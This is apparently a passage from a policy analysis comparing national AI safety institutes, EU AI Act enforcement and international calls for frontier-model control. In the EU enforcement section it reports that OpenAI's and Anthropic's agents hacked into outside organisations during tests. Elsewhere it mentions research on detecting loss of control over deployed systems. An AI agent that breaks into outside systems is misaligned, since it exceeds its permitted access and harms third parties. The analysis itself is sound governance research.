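| Testing before release | Bletchley Declaration, 2023, and the companies' Seoul commitments, 2024 | Called for testing to be mandatory |
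| Independent evaluation | AISI's voluntary access agreements | Asked for enough access for any qualified evaluator |
| Incident reporting | Singapore's guidance on generative AI, 2024 | Asked governments to share the reports |
| Capability thresholds | Seoul commitments and ministers' statement, 2024 | Proposed that states meet when a model crosses one |
| International institution | Mark Carney's proposal for a "technology stability" body, days earlier | Asked UN members to explore creating it |

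Similar wording does not prove copying, and the Call cites no sources. Several of these ideas were common among AI researchers long before governments adopted them. The Call more clearly depends on other people's evidence, since the incidents it describes match what Anthropic, AISI and others had disclosed that summer, and there is no sign that a Norwegian or Finnish institute discovered any of them.

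Norway and Finland could therefore put forward a norm without having invested early themselves, because others had invested and published the results. AISI's work may have contributed to an appeal that Britain did not sign. This would count as British influence if someone could trace the appeal's wording to AISI's findings, but Britain could not control that influence, because any government can use an institute's published evidence to start a campaign.

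The two governments contributed political effort. They condensed technical proposals into one page that 20 governments could accept, and had it ready in the week when most of the world's leaders were in one place. This costs far less than a testing institute. They would probably have had more trouble writing detailed thresholds or judging whether a company had complied, and they left both tasks to others.

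### What has happened since

The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres quickly welcomed the Call. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals for coordination but argued that the urgency required practical solutions.

On 12 November Norway turned to Britain for some of the expertise it lacked. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers agreed to explore closer work between AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body. The two would share good testing practice and knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The governments will also look for ways their international initiatives could support each other, which might bring the Call and Burnham's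 G20 plan closer together. The statement is not binding, and cooperation depends on available resources.

The next test of the Call's influence was a special summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the meeting had heeded the Call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) does not name the initiative. Ranne may be right, but she had an obvious interest in crediting the Call.

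The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action calls on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power. These proposals address Pakistan's concern more directly than the Norwegian and Finnish text does, but would place fewer demands on frontier developers.

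At the close of the summit, Guterres went further than the September signatories, who had only asked states to explore an institution. He urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline. There is no clear evidence yet that the Call has led any developer to change its testing or any government to change its law.

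## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Norway and Finland called for mandatory testing of frontier models. The European Union already requires developers to test these models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that do not. This makes the EU the best contrast with countries that have relied on expertise, meetings and goodwill. China also requires tests, but mainly of chatbots' output.

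### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, have further duties. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and South Korea, so it covers more models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

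*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the further duties. Developers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers must notify the Commission when they are developing such a model, and that these duties also apply to open-source models. On paper, the Act therefore covers Chinese companies that offer powerful open models in Europe.

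In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a safety framework and examines four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and usually brings in outside evaluators. By the time of release, it sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

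Much of this resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. The main difference is that a regulator now receives the developer's reasoning and can ask for more.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Signing is voluntary, but Meta must still meet the same legal duties by other adequate means. Neither xAI nor Meta has reported under Japan's Hiroshima scheme, so the law may already have reached companies that a purely voluntary scheme did not.

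### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to take a model off the market, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

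The AI Office's power to evaluate is the closest equivalent to what AISI does by agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can use this power to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer must give access through a standard connection or other technical means, including source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that draft procedural rules could extend access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. AISI usually gets only a connection for sending prompts.

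However, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation only if documents have proved insufficient or the Act's scientific panel has raised an alert. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

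Staffing is another constraint. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 people, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reports that about 40 more posts should become available across the two teams during 2027. AISI has over 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone.

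### Whether the law has brought access to models

So far, the EU's legal power has produced documents, but not the early access to models that developers give AISI voluntarily. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

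In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. The law allowed the AI Office to send a formal demand backed by a possible fine, whereas a body that relies on goodwill has to accept an inadequate answer or risk the relationship.

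Constantin also reports a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers say its research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU's powers begin only at release, after AISI has done its most useful work. According to Yicai, Brando Benifei, the Act's rapporteur in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post.

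The case of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model also shows how little the law has changed so far. On 2 June Anthropic opened its early-access programme to European bodies, including the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, then lifted the order on 1 July (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*). The European Commission's public response was to warn that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

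Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives a different date, reporting on 10 September that ENISA had gained access three months after selected partners did. ENISA may have had an offer in June and working access only in September. Either way, it got the model through a company's programme, and the US government could stop that access. Britain, with no legal power, had tested an earlier Mythos model in April.

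The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its powers are only four months old and AISI also needed time to win the companies' cooperation. But even with more time, the law will give the EU little basis for demanding a model that an American developer offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

Access would not solve everything either, because developers still decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose these choices without dictating them. Hungary has gone further by proposing to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, much as Burnham has suggested for independent experts.

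Leicht expects European law to give way once it hurts an American company badly enough, and the first large fine under the AI Act would test that. The dispute over Europe's other digital rules is discouraging. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law.

### The cases side by side

Sums in the table are in US dollars, converted at average 2024 exchange rates of £0.78, C$1.37, S$1.34, ¥151 and ₹83.7 to the dollar. "First safety money" means the earliest sum for a body or programme that studies or tests AI safety, so Canada's 2017 research strategy does not count. A "leading company" has trained a model above California's threshold and is not foreign-owned, which excludes Google DeepMind in London.

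| Case | First safety money | Institute's yearly budget | Leading AI companies at home | Power to compel tests | Main text or tool adopted abroad | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023, $128m, partly for other aims | $84m | No | No | Inspect | Survived a new party in power |
| Canada | 2024, $36m over five years | $7m | No | No | None clear | New prime minister, same party |
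| Singapore | 2022, $37m | Unclear | No | No | Company guidance, through ASEAN | New prime minister, same party |
| Japan | 2024, sum unclear | $2.5m, before planned growth | No | No | Hiroshima code and reporting form | New prime ministers, same main party |
| South Korea | 2024, sum unclear | Unclear | No | No, but developers have safety duties | Seoul company commitments, with Britain | Survived a new party in power |
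| France | 2025, no separate sum | No separate budget | No | Through the EU | Paris Call | Same president |
| India | 2024, $2.4m over five years | $0.5m | No | No | New Delhi Declaration | Same prime minister |
| United States | 2024, up to $10m | $10m | Yes | No, but much informal leverage | NIST's evaluation draft, 10²⁶ threshold | Survived with a new mission |
| China | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, mainly on content | UN resolution on capacity building | Same leadership |
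| Norway and Finland | None comparable | No institute | No | Finland through the EU | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Does not apply |
| European Union | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | Parts of the AI Act | Same Commission president |

The British budget figure excludes the extra £120 million announced in October 2026 because it is unclear how many years the money covers. Canada's figure would be higher if the C$50 million in its June strategy is new money.

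The institutes with known budgets together spend a little over $100 million a year, and Britain accounts for about four-fifths of that. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading training run will cost around $1.1 billion in 2026. The institutes' combined yearly spending is therefore about a tenth of what one company may spend on training one model.

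Most of the governments that founded institutes did so within about fifteen months of the Bletchley summit, and most gave them no power over companies. They also tended to justify safety work partly as a way to get more people to use AI. No institute has closed after a change of government, although only Britain, South Korea and the United States have changed the party in power since founding theirs, and the American institute was given a different job.

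### Testing the five explanations

Britain is the best evidence that being early helps. It opened the first state AI safety institute, other governments built similar bodies, and several of them now use its software. Canada fits this explanation worst. It published the first national AI strategy and drafted an AI law in 2022, but other governments didn't take up much of either. Canada's early work was in AI research, whereas Britain moved early on frontier safety, the problem that worried ministers in 2023. Norway and Finland came late to frontier safety but still got 20 countries to support a text, partly because other governments and companies had already published the evidence.

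The effect of spending is hard to separate from that of timing, because Britain was both first and the biggest known spender. Its money paid for a permanent team that can test a model in the days before its release, which smaller institutes lack. Japan is the strongest counterexample to the idea that influence depends on spending, because its institute has about 3 per cent of AISI's budget, yet Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have completed the Hiroshima form two years running. The American institute's small budget is a weaker counterexample, because it leaves out the National Security Agency's expertise.

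The idea that a country gains influence by hosting AI companies fits the United States best. In September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to keep new American models from British testers. The idea fits China worst, because other governments have not clearly adopted China's compulsory tests, even though it has the second-largest group of frontier developers and people around the world use their open models. It also does little to explain why evaluators in the United States use British software.

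The EU offers the best evidence that binding law brings influence abroad. The South Korean and Vietnamese laws resemble the AI Act, and companies mention European legislation when they explain how they govern AI. South Korea fits this pattern worst. Its law sets negligible fines and mostly follows foreign examples, and the country's clearest effect abroad came from the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul. Bradford's theory can explain this, since South Korea has a binding law but neither a very large market nor strict penalties. The law also took effect only in January 2026, so it is early to judge it.

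The Seoul summit is also the best argument for convening others. Three developers already had safety frameworks, and nine more published theirs after the meeting. India's summit is the weakest argument, at least for safety, because its text won more endorsements than any other host's but mentions neither risk nor safety. A host can largely set a meeting's subject but has much less control over what powerful guests will sign.

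No single factor explains these outcomes. The Seoul summit succeeded because Britain and South Korea could bring the companies together, the companies had practices to build on, and the US government was willing to sign. After the US government changed its position, later hosts could bring the companies together just as well but got much weaker texts on safety. American consent therefore seems close to necessary for influencing frontier developers, though not for influencing how other governments test models.

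### Knowledge, wording, company practice and binding rules

The five explanations look more useful when we separate kinds of influence by what they change. Early investment works best for shared knowledge. Inspect, NIST's draft guidance and Singapore's tests in regional languages all came from people governments had paid to learn the subject. Other institutes could use this work without permission from a company or a great power.

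The wording of declarations depends more on convening. A government with no testing team can get a phrase into a declaration if it has good diplomats and raises the issue at the right time. This influence takes little investment but is easy to lose. Language on biological weapons and models that evade oversight appeared in the Seoul ministers' statement but was gone by the Paris summit nine months later.

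Company practice is harder to change. The United States can change it with an informal request, and the EU is trying to do so through law. Middle powers have changed it mainly where companies saw little burden, as with the Hiroshima reports, or had already begun to act, as with the safety frameworks.

Middle powers have had the least direct influence over binding rules, whereas the EU's law and the American 10²⁶ threshold have both served as models for legislators elsewhere. But middle powers can also influence rules indirectly. The Seoul summit helped to spread safety frameworks among companies, and the next year both the EU's code and California's law called for large developers to have one. A government without a large market may do best to help establish a workable practice that bigger jurisdictions can later make compulsory.

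### What research says about the institutes

There is still little research on the institutes as a group. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, compares the British, American and Japanese bodies. It found that all three were technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, alongside research, standards and international cooperation. The study also records the criticism that institutes specialise too narrowly and may duplicate the work of existing bodies, such as those that write standards. It was published too early to measure whether the institutes changed anyone's behaviour.

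Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, identify a gap in the institutes' work. Most safety work tests models in controlled conditions before release, and few people monitor AI systems after organisations deploy them. Drawing on 14 expert interviews, they suggest looking for signs of lost control over AI systems in public sources, such as conversations users post online and records of unexpected connections between computers. They want an international monitoring body that is independent of the developers and works with the institutes.

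Such a body could do part of its work without early access, which makes the idea attractive to middle powers. But it could not see a company's internal records, and Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

### Whether middle powers should build their own models

Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, argue that middle powers should stop bargaining for access to frontier models and train their own together. They say that if a country relies on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict the service, copy the country's data or hold back the best versions. If the country uses less AI to avoid this, its economy and armed forces may fall behind. A partnership would share the cost of training, which is roughly the same however many countries use the models.

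They make a strong case on talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Computing power is a much bigger problem. In the group's data for October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 advanced Nvidia chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The EU plans five large sites with over 100,000 chips each by 2027, but American companies are building quickly too. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion.

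Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who support the same plan, consider distributed training, in which data centres in several countries train one model together, a partial answer. They acknowledge that no one has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models, and that the method does not create more chips.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also argue that access alone would not make Europe safer, because the people who train a model decide which behaviour to reward and how much testing is enough. Members of a partnership could make those decisions themselves. But they do not assume that a partnership would be careful, and it could add another competitor to the race. Its members would need to agree on when to delay a model they had spent billions of dollars on.

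In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested a different partnership, with the United States leading its allies. That would largely solve the chip shortage, but after the restrictions of 2026, allies would want firm guarantees that Washington could not shut them out of a model they had helped pay for.

Governments are still far from either plan. Canada and Germany's joint support for LawZero, up to C$300 million, is about a fifth of the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026, although LawZero is not trying to match the largest models. South Korea is spending far more, but on a national project.

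### The African case for an institute

African governments have argued for a voice in AI safety from a much weaker starting point. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that no country on the continent had a dedicated AI safety institute. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in one index showed any activity, by the government or anyone else, on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Kenya, a founding member of the institutes' network, was the only one with all three types of activity: government policy, government action and work by outside groups.

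The paper proposes a five-point plan that includes an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly safety forum at the African Union. Foreign institutes may miss the risks that matter most locally. For example, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tension. Singapore's red-teaming exercise supports the case for testing in more languages, since it found that protections were weaker outside English.

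The main obstacle is computing power. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to run complex automated evaluations. A shared institute could still concentrate on local languages and uses, where it would know more than AISI. This would be a reasonable aim even if it never changed how American companies train their models, because African ministries and hospitals need to know which products to buy.

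### Limits of the comparison

The table has only eleven cases for five explanations, and six of the cases have no usable figure for an institute's budget. A difference in one or two cases could change the result. For instance, if Japan had not held the G7 presidency in 2023, its small institute would no longer look like evidence against spending.

The countries also decided for themselves whether to invest. Britain founded an institute because it already had strong universities, experienced intelligence agencies and close relations with Washington, which might have given it influence anyway. Wealth may matter too, since high-income countries were better prepared overall to govern frontier AI in the World Internet Conference report's assessment of 24 states. Institutes were not assigned at random among similar countries, so nobody can say how much AISI itself added to Britain's influence.

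Several governments acted at the same time for the same reasons. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 alarmed ministers in many countries, and so did the incidents of summer 2026. Some of what looks like governments copying each other was probably governments responding to the same news. The change of American president in 2025 also affected almost every case.

Much of the evidence comes from government sources with a reason to exaggerate. British ministries describe the reach of British software, Chinese state media report support for China's organisation, and a Finnish minister credited the outcome in Bridgetown to her own country's appeal. Public evidence can also understate the institutes' influence, because they share their most sensitive findings privately. If AISI has ever persuaded a company to delay a model, the evidence is probably in unpublished emails.
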